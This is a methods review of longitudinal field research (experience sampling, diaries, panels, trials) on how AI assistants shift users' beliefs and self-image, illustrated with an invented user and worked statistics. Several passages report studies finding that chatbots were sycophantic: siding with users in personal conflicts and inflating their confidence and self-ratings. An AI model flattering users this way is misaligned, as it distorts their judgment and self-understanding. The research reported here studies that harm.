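# Longitudinal field methods for measuring how AI assistants change users' beliefs and self-image

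## What is measured, and why it takes weeks

In longitudinal field methods, researchers study the same people repeatedly as they go about their ordinary lives. Psychologists and sociologists have long used these methods to follow moods, habits and opinions. Researchers now also use them to find out whether regular use of AI assistants changes what people believe or how they see themselves. Assistants here are conversational AI systems that people use for their own purposes, such as ChatGPT, Claude or a companion app.

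Marta, an invented but ordinary user, talks to an assistant most evenings. She asks about a loan she is paying off and about her brother, who wants to borrow money from her. In March she thought that families should look after their own and that she was hopeless with money. By June she thinks that the government should guarantee everyone an income, that her brother has been exploiting her, and that she handles money rather well. Did the assistant cause these changes?

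Marta herself can't be sure. Her brother may have behaved badly in April, or she may have had a raise. Her memory of what she thought in March has probably drifted toward what she thinks now. Her chat logs would be of limited help. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a random sample of a million Claude conversations were requests for personal guidance. Of those, 12% concerned relationships and 11% personal finance. In a quarter of the relationship conversations Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or to praise, for instance by siding against a partner on one person's account of a quarrel. This gives some reason to wonder whether her assistant affected Marta's view of her brother. But Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

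To do better, researchers would have needed Marta's answers from March, before the change, and an estimate of what she would have thought in June without the assistant. They can make that estimate only from data on other people, so everything they learn about an assistant's effect is about groups.

### Turning beliefs into answers

A belief is what a person holds to be true or right. This includes beliefs about facts, judgments about one's own life ("my brother is in the wrong"), and attitudes, which are views for or against something, such as a policy. Confidence is how sure the person is of a belief, and it can change while the belief stays the same.

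Political scientists usually measure an attitude with a statement and five possible answers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked people every week whether the US government should "provide every American with a Universal Basic Income", a monthly sum sufficient for basic shelter, health care and food. The answers ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Such an item takes seconds to answer, but it is coarse, because someone's support could weaken considerably while their answer stayed at "agree". In the final survey, Velez and colleagues added two related items, one about a payment of $1,500 a month and one about guaranteeing everyone enough to live on. They averaged the three to partly cancel out the quirks of each item's wording.

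A slider from 0 to 100 records smaller changes in belief. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people set one before and after reading an AI reply. They rated the probability that a factual claim was true, or how much they agreed with an opinion. They could not choose 50, so everyone had to take a side. The study distinguishes a belief switch, where the person crosses to the other side, from a belief shift, which is how far the person moves toward or away from the AI's position. If Marta's rating of "my brother will pay me back" falls from 80 to 60, she has shifted by 20 points without switching. If it falls from 55 to 45, she has switched with a shift of only 10 points.

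A rating near 50 is ambiguous, though. Marta may know that her brother repays about half of what he borrows, or she may have no idea. Researchers can tell which by asking for a separate confidence rating. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of rating in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which used brief chatbot conversations. In their gun control experiment, people rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

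Judgments about private life need their own questions, because standard survey items about policy don't cover matters like Marta's situation with her brother. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated how much they had been in the right in a personal conflict. Those who had interacted with a sycophantic model rated themselves more in the right than those who had interacted with a franker one. Marta's case involves the same kind of belief, but each participant in the experiments had only one interaction.

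### Turning self-image into answers

Self-image is how a person sees herself. It includes self-esteem (how much she values herself), self-efficacy (her confidence in her abilities) and how she thinks she compares with other people.

The shortest measure of self-esteem is one sentence, "I have high self-esteem", which people rate from 1 (not very true of me) to 7 (very true of me). *Data on Connection With the Natural Environment*, a study of allotment holders that used it, gives its reliability as .75, which means that roughly three quarters of the variation in people's answers reflects real differences and the rest is noise. A longer questionnaire would be more reliable on a single occasion, but answering it repeatedly would try people's patience. For that reason, *Validity and reliability of the arabic version* recommends the single item for field studies with many assessments.

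Self-efficacy scales can be general or tied to a task. The General Self-Efficacy Scale, by Ralf Schwarzer and Matthias Jerusalem, has ten statements about coping with difficulties, each with four possible answers. Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, needed a measure that could change from day to day, so they wrote five items for design students, including "Today, I believe I can complete my design learning tasks". Three months of budgeting help might well raise Marta's confidence with money without changing her general self-efficacy, and a researcher who used only the general scale would then report no change.

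Researchers ask people to rate themselves against the average person. Rathje and colleagues did this for traits such as intelligence and empathy, and found that sycophantic chatbots raised these ratings. A high rating is not necessarily wrong, since many people are more empathetic than average, but a rise after a flattering conversation looks suspicious.

Self-concept clarity, a less familiar measure, is the extent to which a person's beliefs about herself are clear, consistent with one another and stable over time, whatever their content. The standard scale has twelve items, such as "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another", where agreement lowers the score. Manchiraju (2026), in *Self-concept clarity*, stresses that this differs from self-esteem, since someone can have a clear but thoroughly negative view of herself, or feel good about herself in a vague way. An assistant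 that told Marta every evening that she was wonderful could in principle raise her self-esteem while leaving her more confused about who she is. Manchiraju also notes a weakness in the scale, since a person confused about herself may be a poor judge of how confused she is.

All of these questions share a weakness, which is that some people favour the ends of any scale and others avoid them. Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, cite evidence that such habits persist for years, and that most people cannot reliably tell more than six or seven answer options apart. Longitudinal researchers have an advantage in dealing with these habits, because subtracting Marta's March answer from her June answer largely removes any habit she brings to every survey. Some of the effect remains, because someone who ticked the top box in March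 cannot choose a higher one in June.

### What one conversation leaves out

Most research on AI persuasion takes place in one sitting. Researchers ask for a person's view on a topic, pay the person to discuss it with a chatbot, and ask again. Velez and colleagues describe this as measuring how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is under way. That is sensible to measure, but it is different from what happens to Marta.

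Effects may fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave both sides. People who heard only praise came away with warmer views than those who heard both sides. Three weeks later about two fifths of that difference had gone, although the estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of the loss. A second survey is enough to check for this, and some single-conversation studies include one. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs, and the drop was still there up to 21 days later.

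A follow-up survey can't show whether effects accumulate, however, because it follows only one dose. Fifty mild remarks over a spring might have a combined effect on Marta, or she might stop noticing them after the third. Users' relationship with the assistant also changes. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues began any persuasion about basic income, users' average trust in the new assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists further reasons to distrust a first session: early excitement about a tool wears off, and people gradually learn what it is good for, adjust it to their needs and use it in ways its designers never planned.

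When nobody was paying them to discuss a given topic, users of the platform that Velez and colleagues built seldom talked about abortion (0.04% of conversations) or immigration (0.3%). Everyday questions of money and work made up 4.5%. A chatbot that could change anyone's mind about abortion would therefore have little chance to do it. It would more likely influence users on a subject like Marta's loan, which she brings up herself.

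The position paper *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) argues that people who evaluate language models should measure how users change over time, as well as the text a model produces at one moment. Its main example is a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks may indicate an illness, even though the amount of text is much the same. The paper calls for measures of how people change, data sets of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that account for long-term harm. It also favours software that estimates psychological scores directly from what people write, but cautions that a user who never mentions a feeling may still have it.

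The paper contains no new data, and its argument depends on the hypothesis that many harms build up gradually. Velez and colleagues looked for a growing effect in seven weekly surveys and found no clear sign of one. But only repeated measurement could have produced this finding, so if anything it supports the case for measuring.

### Four ways to follow people

In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), which some researchers call experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to answer a few short questions about the present moment. People answer within hours of a conversation, so their memory of it has little time to change.

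In a diary study, people answer fixed questions or report in their own words, either once a day or after each relevant event. Li and colleagues, for example, sent students a roughly ten-minute questionnaire at 8:30 p.m. on 14 teaching days.

A panel is a group of people who answer the same survey several times, weeks or months apart. Each round is called a wave. Panels suit beliefs that change slowly, but the researcher doesn't learn what happened between waves.

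In a randomised experiment, researchers decide at random which assistant each person gets, or whether they get one at all, and later compare the groups. This is the only one of the four methods in which researchers control the supposed cause.

| Method | Interval between answers | Usual duration | Typical burden | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | A few hours | One to four weeks | One to three minutes, several times a day | Do people feel surer of themselves in the hours after a conversation? |
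| Diary | A day, or one relevant event | One to four weeks | Five to ten minutes a day | Does a day of heavy use precede a day of higher self-efficacy? |
| Panel | Weeks to months | Months to years | Ten to thirty minutes per wave | Do people whose use grows also change their views? |
| Randomised experiment | Any of these | Three to twelve weeks | Surveys, plus an agreed amount of use | Does this assistant cause a change that another would not? |

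EMA, diaries and panels set when participants answer questions, while randomisation determines which treatment each participant gets, so a study can combine them. Velez and colleagues used both a lottery and weekly surveys.

### Standard deviation units

Studies use different scales, and a half-point change on a five-point item isn't comparable to a half-point change on a slider. Researchers therefore express effects as a fraction of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary across people.

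Suppose five people answer a five-point item with 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The average is 3, and the squared distances from it are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which sum to 4. Dividing that sum by one less than the number of people gives 1. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of this, which is also 1. If an assistant raises the average by 0.2 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. If the standard deviation were 2, the same 0.2 points would be 0.1 SD.

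In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved participants by an average of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on the five-point scale. The average would have changed by about the same amount if half of the participants had moved one full step and the rest had not moved.

The size of a standardized effect depends on which standard deviation the researcher divides by. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 105 people tried to work out a hidden number rule with the help of an ordinary GPT chatbot, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. The reported effect, 0.24, is 5.4 divided by 22.7, the standard deviation of people's changes in confidence. The standard deviation of their answers may differ. If answers vary equally on both occasions and correlate at r, the standard deviation of the changes is that of the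 answers times √(2(1 − r)). For a stable belief with r = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.63, so the same change gives an effect of 0.2 when divided by the standard deviation of the answers and 0.32 when divided by that of the changes.

### Confounding and random assignment

Comparing people who use an assistant a lot with people who don't can show an effect where there is none. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half are in debt. Those in debt score 3 on a seven-point scale of confidence with money, those not in debt score 5, and the assistant has no effect on anyone. People in debt have more to ask, so 80 of them use the assistant daily, compared with 20 of those not in debt. Daily users therefore average 3.4 and everyone else averages 4.6.

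The daily users then average (80 × 3 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 3.4, and everyone else averages 4.6. The assistant seems to lower people's confidence by 1.2 points, but debt accounts for the whole difference. Debt is a confounder because it affects both assistant use and confidence, which produces an association between them.

Random assignment removes the link. If the researchers toss a coin for each person, about 50 of the indebted and 50 of the others get the assistant, and both groups average 4. Tossing a coin also balances whatever the researchers didn't think to measure, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

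*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that produced both experimental and correlational evidence. The conditions that the researchers assigned had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned kinds of conversation but let participants decide how much to talk, so the effect of heavy use remains confounded. The trial therefore doesn't establish that lonely people seek out chatbots or that chatbots do no harm.

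### Within one person and between people

Whether using the assistant goes with feeling more capable can be studied between people or within a person. The between-person question is whether heavier users feel more capable than lighter users. The within-person question is whether a user, say Marta, feels more capable in the weeks when she uses it more than she usually does. One association can be positive while the other is negative.

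Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, collect examples. People who work fast on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Higher childhood IQ goes with more drinking in adulthood, and nobody infers that a drink makes one cleverer. With assistants it could look like this, for Marta and a second invented user, Daniel:

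| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, evenings with the assistant | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Marta, confidence with money | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Daniel, evenings with the assistant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Daniel, confidence with money | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Marta uses the assistant on more evenings than Daniel and is more confident, by half a point for each extra evening. But each of them is less confident in weeks when they use it more, also by half a point per evening. A researcher who fitted one line to all six weeks of data would get a gain of 0.36 points per evening, which describes neither the difference between Marta and Daniel nor the change within each of them.

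To separate differences between people from changes within each person, researchers compute each person's average and subtract it from each of that person's values. Marta's third week becomes 7 − 6 = +1, one evening more than usual for her. Researchers then enter the averages (between-person differences) and the deviations (within-person differences) in the statistical model as separate predictors. *Justification trajectories for pension inequality in Chile (2016–2023)* uses this method to separate Chileans who generally believe more in meritocracy from those whose belief has risen.

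Between-person and within-person associations sometimes agree in real data. *Disentangling between- and within-person associations of psychological distress and mental well-being*, an experience-sampling study of university students, found that well-being and distress were negatively associated both between people (−.36) and within them (−.43). The two kinds of association differed in *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, where people who used fewer apps than was normal for them tended to have lost interest in things, but people who habitually used few apps showed no such tendency. According to Kievit and colleagues, a group pattern can be applied to individuals only under very strict conditions. Roughly, everyone must follow the same process, and that process must stay the same over time. Users who are still learning what an assistant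 is for can hardly meet these conditions.

Comparing Marta with herself removes the influence of everything about her that stays constant, such as her upbringing and temperament, but not of things that change from week to week. In the example, the arrival of bills may have led both users to open the assistant more often and may also have lowered their confidence. *A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data* recommends three things for making stronger claims about within-person effects without an experiment: repeated measurements of the same thing, attention to which change came first, and a model that separates differences between people from changes within a person. Even with all three, the effect of the bills could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant if Marta turned to it in the week they arrived and lost confidence only the week after.

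## Ecological momentary assessment: questions during the day

In 1975 researchers at the University of Chicago began giving people pagers and asking them to fill in a short form whenever the pager went off. Two of the group, the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson, called the procedure the experience sampling method. In a typical study the pager sounded seven to ten times a day for a week, at unpredictable times. People took about two minutes to write down where they were, what they were doing and thinking, and how they felt. Some items concerned self-image, such as "Did you feel good about yourself?", with answers from 0 to 9.

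*Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) in behavorial medicine* (Stone and Shiffman, 1994) introduced the name EMA for this kind of work in health research. "Ecological" refers to the setting, the person's own daily life.

Both groups distrusted memory. Stone and Shiffman (2002), in *Capturing momentary, self-report data*, describe reports made afterwards as prone to bias and distortion. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient*, a paper on clinical trials, cites consistent discrepancies between the pain and mood people report at the time and what they recall later. People carrying the Chicago pagers reported idling, such as staring out of the window, more than 5% of the time. Idling did not appear in the older studies, in which people wrote up their day afterwards.

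People probably forget dull conversations with an assistant in the same way. Brown (2026) argues that people who describe their use from memory mention the impressive successes and failures and leave out the routine uses. For *How Are People Using AI Daily?*, a report for the research firm dscout, Brown therefore questioned more than 2,000 users of ChatGPT and Gemini while they were using the assistants.

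### When to ask

To schedule random prompts, researchers divide the day into blocks, and a program picks a random moment in each. *Tracking daily fatigue fluctuations in multiple sclerosis* used six 100-minute blocks between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m., with at least 30 minutes between prompts. The blocks keep prompts from bunching together, and the random timing keeps them from always landing on the same part of someone's routine. The answers therefore give a fair picture of the person's day, including uneventful hours.

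Fixed prompt times are simpler. *Enhancing group lifestyle intervention for depression with ecological momentary assessment* used an app that prompted people at noon, 3, 6 and 9 p.m., with up to four reminders five minutes apart. Equal gaps also make it easier to relate one answer to the next. But if a participant opens the assistant at 9:15 every evening, the 9 p.m. prompt will always arrive just before the chat, not after it.

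Researchers can also ask the questions when a particular event occurs. In the older form, participants start the report themselves, and often they don't. *Understanding Pregnancy and Postpartum Health Using Ecological Momentary Assessment and Mobile Technology* left out such reports partly because participants in an earlier study, on temptations to eat, had made little use of them. Software that detects the event removes this problem, and a chat with an AI assistant is unusually easy to detect.

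A mixed schedule suits events that last a while. In *Assessing Psychological Variables on Mobile Devices*, Goetz, Steiner and colleagues had 97 students switch on an app whenever they began to study. The app then sent five signals at random moments, at least ten minutes apart. This produced 1,881 answers in two weeks, all from study sessions. A researcher could do the same with someone who works alongside an assistant for hours, because questions asked only at the end of the chat would not come until evening.

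### A protocol for assistant users

Suppose researchers want to know whether Marta feels more capable and confident after talking to her AI assistant. For two weeks, with her consent, they receive the times of her chats but not the contents.

1. When Marta has sent no message for ten minutes, the software treats the chat as over and her phone shows three sliders from 0 to 100: her mood right now, how good she feels about herself right now, and how confident she is right now about handling money.
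2. The phone also prompts her at one random moment in each of four three-hour blocks between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., with the same three sliders.
3. Every prompt ends with one short question about what she has been doing.
4. Afterwards the researchers use the chat times to sort the random prompts. Those with no chat in the previous two hours are the comparison moments. The others show how quickly any effect of a chat fades.

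A ten-minute wait is short enough to catch the feeling while it is fresh, but it will sometimes interrupt Marta when she has only gone to make tea. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) treated 30 minutes of silence as the end of a conversation in its analysis of logs from the chatbot Cleverbot. That is sensible for counting conversations, but a mood can change in half an hour.

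A prompt should take equally long to complete whichever answer participants give, or they soon learn which answer lets them finish sooner. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* (Bilston, Daniels and colleagues, 2026), 169 young adults rated how happy and how included they felt after their most important contact with another person in the past two hours. They did this three times a day for a week. To prevent the timing problem, those who had had no contact answered a similar number of questions about being alone. Participants gave less positive ratings after online contact than after meeting in person, though the effects were small. Researchers could adapt this design to AI users by adding "an AI assistant" to the list of contacts.

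Without the random prompts, the researchers could not show an effect. If Marta's confidence averaged 62 after chats, they couldn't tell whether that was high or low for her, because they would have no other answers to compare it with. Asking her at the start of each chat as well would help somewhat. But people often open an assistant because something is bothering them, and bad moments tend to pass on their own. If her confidence rose five points over a quarter of an hour, the assistant could have caused the improvement, or it could have happened anyway.

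The random prompts supply the missing answers, so Marta can serve as her own control, which is the idea behind the case-crossover design in epidemiology. But Marta still decides when to chat. If she chats in the evening, when she is home and relaxed, the researchers must compare those answers with answers from other evenings, not from the middle of her working day.

### The multilevel model

The data have two levels, since each answer belongs to a moment and each moment belongs to a person. A multilevel model describes both:

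Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(Cᵢₜ − C̄ᵢ) + β₂C̄ᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the answer of person i at moment t, say Marta's confidence at her third prompt.
- Cᵢₜ is 1 if a chat has just ended and 0 if the prompt is a comparison moment.
- C̄ᵢ is the average of Cᵢₜ for person i, that is, the share of that person's answers that follow a chat.
- β₀ is the expected answer of an average person with no chats at all.
- β₁ is the within-person effect: how much higher people answer after a chat than they themselves answer at other moments.
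- β₂ is the between-person difference: how people with a larger share of after-chat answers differ in general from people with a smaller share.
- uᵢ is the amount by which person i usually answers higher or lower than the model would otherwise predict.
- eᵢₜ is whatever is left over at that moment, such as a bad night's sleep or a careless thumb on the slider.

Researchers often let β₁ vary from person to person as well, because a chat that lifts Marta may annoy Daniel.

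The model has no memory. If Marta was low at noon, she is probably still rather low at two, and this has nothing to do with a chat at half past one. A lagged version adds her previous answer, measured from her own average:

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(Cᵢₜ − C̄ᵢ) + β₂C̄ᵢ + φ(Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − Ȳᵢ) + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the person's previous answer and Ȳᵢ is the average of all their answers. The new coefficient φ (phi) is the share of a deviation from that average that carries over to the next prompt. If φ is 0.5 and Marta was 6 points below her average last time, the model predicts that she will be 3 points below it now, before accounting for any chat.

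Take five of Marta's answers from a single day, and suppose that the researchers have estimated φ at 0.5 from everyone's data.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat just ended (C) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence with money (Y) | 52 | 50 | 60 | 54 | 64 |
| Deviation from her average of 56 | −4 | −6 | +4 | −2 | +8 |
| Carried over from previous answer | – | −2 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
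| Deviation minus carry-over | – | −4 | +7 | −4 | +9 |

For the simple model, Marta's average of C is 0.4, so the deviation in C is +0.6 for a chat and −0.4 for a comparison moment. Multiplying each deviation in C by the matching deviation in Y and adding the products gives 1.6 + 2.4 + 2.4 + 0.8 + 4.8 = 12. The squared deviations in C add up to 1.2, and 12 / 1.2 = 10, so Marta is on average 10 points more confident after chats. With only one person, this is the same as subtracting her average at comparison moments (52) from her average after chats (62).

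The lagged estimate uses the last row. The remainders average +8 after the two chats and −4 at the two comparison moments, a difference of 12. This is larger than 10 because both chats came when Marta had just been below her usual level, and without them she would probably have stayed below it.

Five answers from one woman are too few to support a conclusion, so the multilevel model makes the same comparison within every participant and averages the results, giving more weight to people with many answers of both kinds.

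In the lagged version, researchers often leave out the first prompt of the day because last night's answer predicts this morning's poorly. A single φ also assumes roughly equal gaps between answers, but a chat may end ten minutes or four hours after a random prompt. When each person has given only a few answers, estimates of φ tend to be too low, because each person's average includes the answers that the model predicts.

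Researchers can also test the reverse, whether feeling low leads people to pick up the device. Elmer, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults*, tested both directions by combining phone logs with prompts, in one sample of 225 people and two small ones. People were lonelier than usual after an hour of heavier phone use, especially social media use, and they also used the phone more in the hour after feeling lonely. These associations were weak, at most 0.08 in standardized units. If the researchers had tested only whether phone use predicted loneliness, they could easily have mistaken a habit of lonely people for an effect of the phone. The same analysis would work for assistants, with chat times in place of phone logs.

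### Which changes EMA can catch

Mood, certainty and momentary self-esteem can all change within a few hours. In *Identity in interaction*, people rated at each prompt how they saw themselves and how they thought others saw them, in random order. How much a feeling changes depends on the person and the feeling. Goetz and colleagues sampled 106 adults six times a day for a week. One participant felt about equally capable throughout, while the personal importance of what they were doing varied considerably.

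Asking several times a day is less useful for settled beliefs. If Marta agrees at ten in the morning that the government should guarantee everyone an income, she'll very likely agree at one, four and seven. She will also remember her earlier answer and may repeat it to save time. Velez and colleagues found that an openly persuasive conversation can shift such an attitude at once, but Marta rarely has conversations like that. Four questions a day about basic income would mostly record the same answer. Her certainty that her brother will repay her is a better target, because she talks about him often and a slider can record a drop of a few points.

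A less obvious limitation is that EMA can understate effects that last. Suppose that every evening chat makes Marta permanently one point more confident. After 14 days she has gained 14 points, but β₁ is only about 1 because it compares her confidence after each chat with her confidence earlier that day, which already includes the gains from previous chats. EMA is therefore good at finding effects that fade by the next day, but poor at finding the slow changes that people worry about most. Researchers can add a term for the day of the study to capture the rise, but they can't determine from Marta's answers alone whether her confidence would have risen anyway.

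Webb, Hilt and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, say that repeated prompts are worth using in a trial only if the answers are reliable, change when people do, and add information to an ordinary questionnaire. By that standard, EMA is worth using to measure Marta's self-esteem after chats, but a survey every few weeks would be enough for her political views.

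### Studies of AI users

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues ran the best-known study in this area, which lasted a week. They randomly assigned people either to talk to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, rating their loneliness before and after, or only to rate their loneliness once a day. Another group only predicted how they would feel. The analysis covers 314 people who completed all seven chats and 362 who completed all seven ratings. On a 100-point scale, loneliness averaged 36.64 before chats and 30.74 after, a drop of 0.20 SD. The drop was largest on the first day and similar across the other six.

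Loneliness before and after chats declined by 0.92 points a day over the week, but it also declined by 1.42 points a day in the control group, whose members had talked to no one. Without the control group, the first decline would have looked like a cumulative benefit of the chats. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily check-in itself as a kind of care.

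After a chat, people were about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group. The control group's average was therefore about 36, almost the same as the chat group's average before each day's conversation. Apparently the chats did reduce loneliness, but the effect wore off by the next day. The design only approximates EMA, because the researchers scheduled the chats and did not prompt anyone at other times. The control group also had no comparable 15-minute activity.

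In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 102 people who already used role-play companions, which are chatbots that stay in character as a friend, a mentor or a lover. Participants spent a week chatting with characters on a platform the researchers had built to resemble Character.ai. Each day, they reported their mood with emojis when they first logged in, after five minutes of chat and after ten, for a total of 21 reports each and 2,142 in all. They also filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after the week of chats, and after another week without chats.

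Deng and colleagues divided the participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood rose during chats in all four groups, and the rise was significant in three. Depression scores fell over the week of chats in the two groups that had started with moderate or high scores. In one of these, a group of ten people, the scores rose again in the week after. The researchers conclude that companions can bring short-term relief while masking longer-term deterioration.

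The evidence for the deterioration is thin. There was no group without a companion, and people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway. The rise in the group of ten is reported with a Z statistic of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.040, but a Z of 1.05 ordinarily corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. Even the rise in mood during chats is hard to interpret, because all the mood reports came from chat sessions.

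A few studies also measure self-image. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes a chatbot whose users could rate their confidence and body satisfaction from 0 to 100 before and after a short exercise. These ratings, too, were all collected around the event. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, self-esteem differed between friendly chats with an AI and journaling, while the sense of dependence on AI was nearly the same (2.66 and 2.61). But self-esteem was the only one of about ten well-being measures to differ, and with that many comparisons, one may differ by chance.

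The Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin is using prompts to study flow, the state of being so absorbed in a demanding task that one loses track of time and oneself. According to the institute's *Psychological Effects of AI in Everyday Environments*, the project covers people who program, write or chat with generative AI. The description gives aims and methods but no findings. Flow is hard to sample this way because a phone prompt asking whether someone is absorbed probably ends the absorption.

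AI companies are best placed to ask such questions because they know when a chat ends. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) surveyed users of the ChatGPT website through a pop-up with 11 optional questions, mainly about whether they regarded ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. But this was a single survey and appeared only on the website, although the study was partly about a voice mode that had started out on phones.

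None of these studies tracked what people believed about the subjects they had discussed. In the closest, *Generative Confidants* (2026), participants reported after each chat for emotional support how much they had trusted the chatbot, which is a belief about the assistant. This gap is unlikely to be filled soon if researchers follow current priorities. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 research agenda, calls for EMA of young people's chatbot use alongside measures of suicidal thoughts, symptoms and treatment, which are more urgent. Measuring beliefs would add only one slider to each prompt, but researchers would first have to find out which beliefs each person was likely to talk about.

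## Diary studies: daily reports and written accounts

In March, no researcher would have thought to ask Marta whether her brother was exploiting her. She could have raised the subject herself in a written diary, with a few sentences each evening about what she had discussed with her assistant and what she now thought.

When everyone answers the same questions every day, researchers can calculate whether days of heavy use tend to precede days of higher confidence, and by how much. Researchers can't calculate this from written entries, but they can learn what happened in a conversation, how the person explains a change of mind, and which beliefs the daily questions should have covered.

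### Fixed questions: the design students

Li and colleagues used a fixed set of daily questions to study whether Chinese design students feel more capable after using generative AI. Five items covered that day's use of AI for design tasks in general, finding inspiration, producing or comparing solutions, revising work, and developing and expressing ideas. Five more covered self-efficacy in completing tasks, having valuable ideas, solving problems, improving work after feedback, and moving projects forward. Students answered each item on a scale from 1 to 7, and the items appeared in a new random order each day. The researchers averaged each set of five, which gave each student two scores per day.

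The 260 students completed 3,558 of 3,640 possible reports (97.75%), and 230 of them missed none. A payment of 60 yuan for a full set probably helped. The completion rate is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues calculated it after removing 52 of the 312 students who had signed up, and students had to complete enough reports to stay in the analysis.

Students who generally used AI more were also more confident, with a correlation of 0.32. But on days when a student used AI more than usual, their confidence was hardly any higher (0.04).

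### The two equations

A same-day correlation can't show which came first. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a dynamic structural equation model (DSEM), which relates each day's answers to those of the day before. The person-centred model for momentary prompts had one outcome, the person's answer. A DSEM can have an equation for each of two variables, so that each one predicts the other:

Sᵢₜ = φ₁Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ₁Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ

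Aᵢₜ = φ₂Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ₂Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + dᵢₜ

- Sᵢₜ is how far student i's self-efficacy on day t lies above or below that student's own average.
- Aᵢₜ is the same for AI use.
- φ₁ is the share of a deviation in self-efficacy that carries over to the next teaching day. The estimate is 0.138.
- φ₂ is the share of a deviation in AI use that carries over, estimated at 0.198.
- γ₁ (gamma) is the change in self-efficacy that goes with higher AI use the day before, estimated at 0.043.
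- γ₂ is the change in AI use that goes with higher self-efficacy the day before, estimated at 0.059.
- eᵢₜ and dᵢₜ are whatever the previous day's answers don't predict.

These estimates are in units of a student's ordinary day-to-day spread. Suppose on Tuesday a student uses AI one unit more than usual and feels one unit less capable than usual. The model predicts that on Wednesday her sense of capability will be 0.138 × (−1) + 0.043 × 1 = −0.095 units from her average, so she would still feel slightly less capable than usual. Without the extra AI use, the prediction would be −0.138.

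Each coefficient can vary between students, and the figures above are averages across students. A DSEM also estimates each student's true average together with the other parameters, which largely avoids underestimating φ.

Li and colleagues estimated the model with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that γ₁ lies between 0.006 and 0.077, and that γ₂ lies between 0.023 and 0.095. Both ranges exclude zero, though the first barely does. The ranges overlap too much to tell which direction is stronger.

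The students had weekends off, so the model relates Monday's answers to Friday's as if Friday were the day before.

### How large the associations are

Converting the estimates into points on the seven-point scale requires the within-student standard deviation. The standard deviation of all self-efficacy scores was 1.16, and 46.6% of their variance came from stable differences between students, so the within-student standard deviation is about 1.16 × √(1 − 0.466) = 0.85 points. The same calculation for AI use gives 0.81.

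A student who used AI 0.81 points more than usual thus tended to score 0.043 × 0.85 = 0.036 points higher on self-efficacy the next teaching day. Moving one of the five answers by one step, the smallest change a student can make, changes that student's average by 0.2. A rise of 0.036 across all students is therefore equivalent to fewer than one student in five moving one answer up one step while the rest change nothing. In the other direction, feeling 0.85 points more capable than usual went with 0.048 points more AI use, equivalent to about one student in four moving one answer up one step.

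The model does not allow the small daily association to build up over time. A single day of heavier use is associated with a rise in confidence of 0.043 units the next day, about 0.014 the day after, and almost none after that. The equations describe departures from a fixed average, with no term for slow change in that average. If AI use and confidence had both drifted upward over the three weeks for unrelated reasons, both would have been below average early on and above it later, and the estimates of γ₁ and γ₂ would have been too high.

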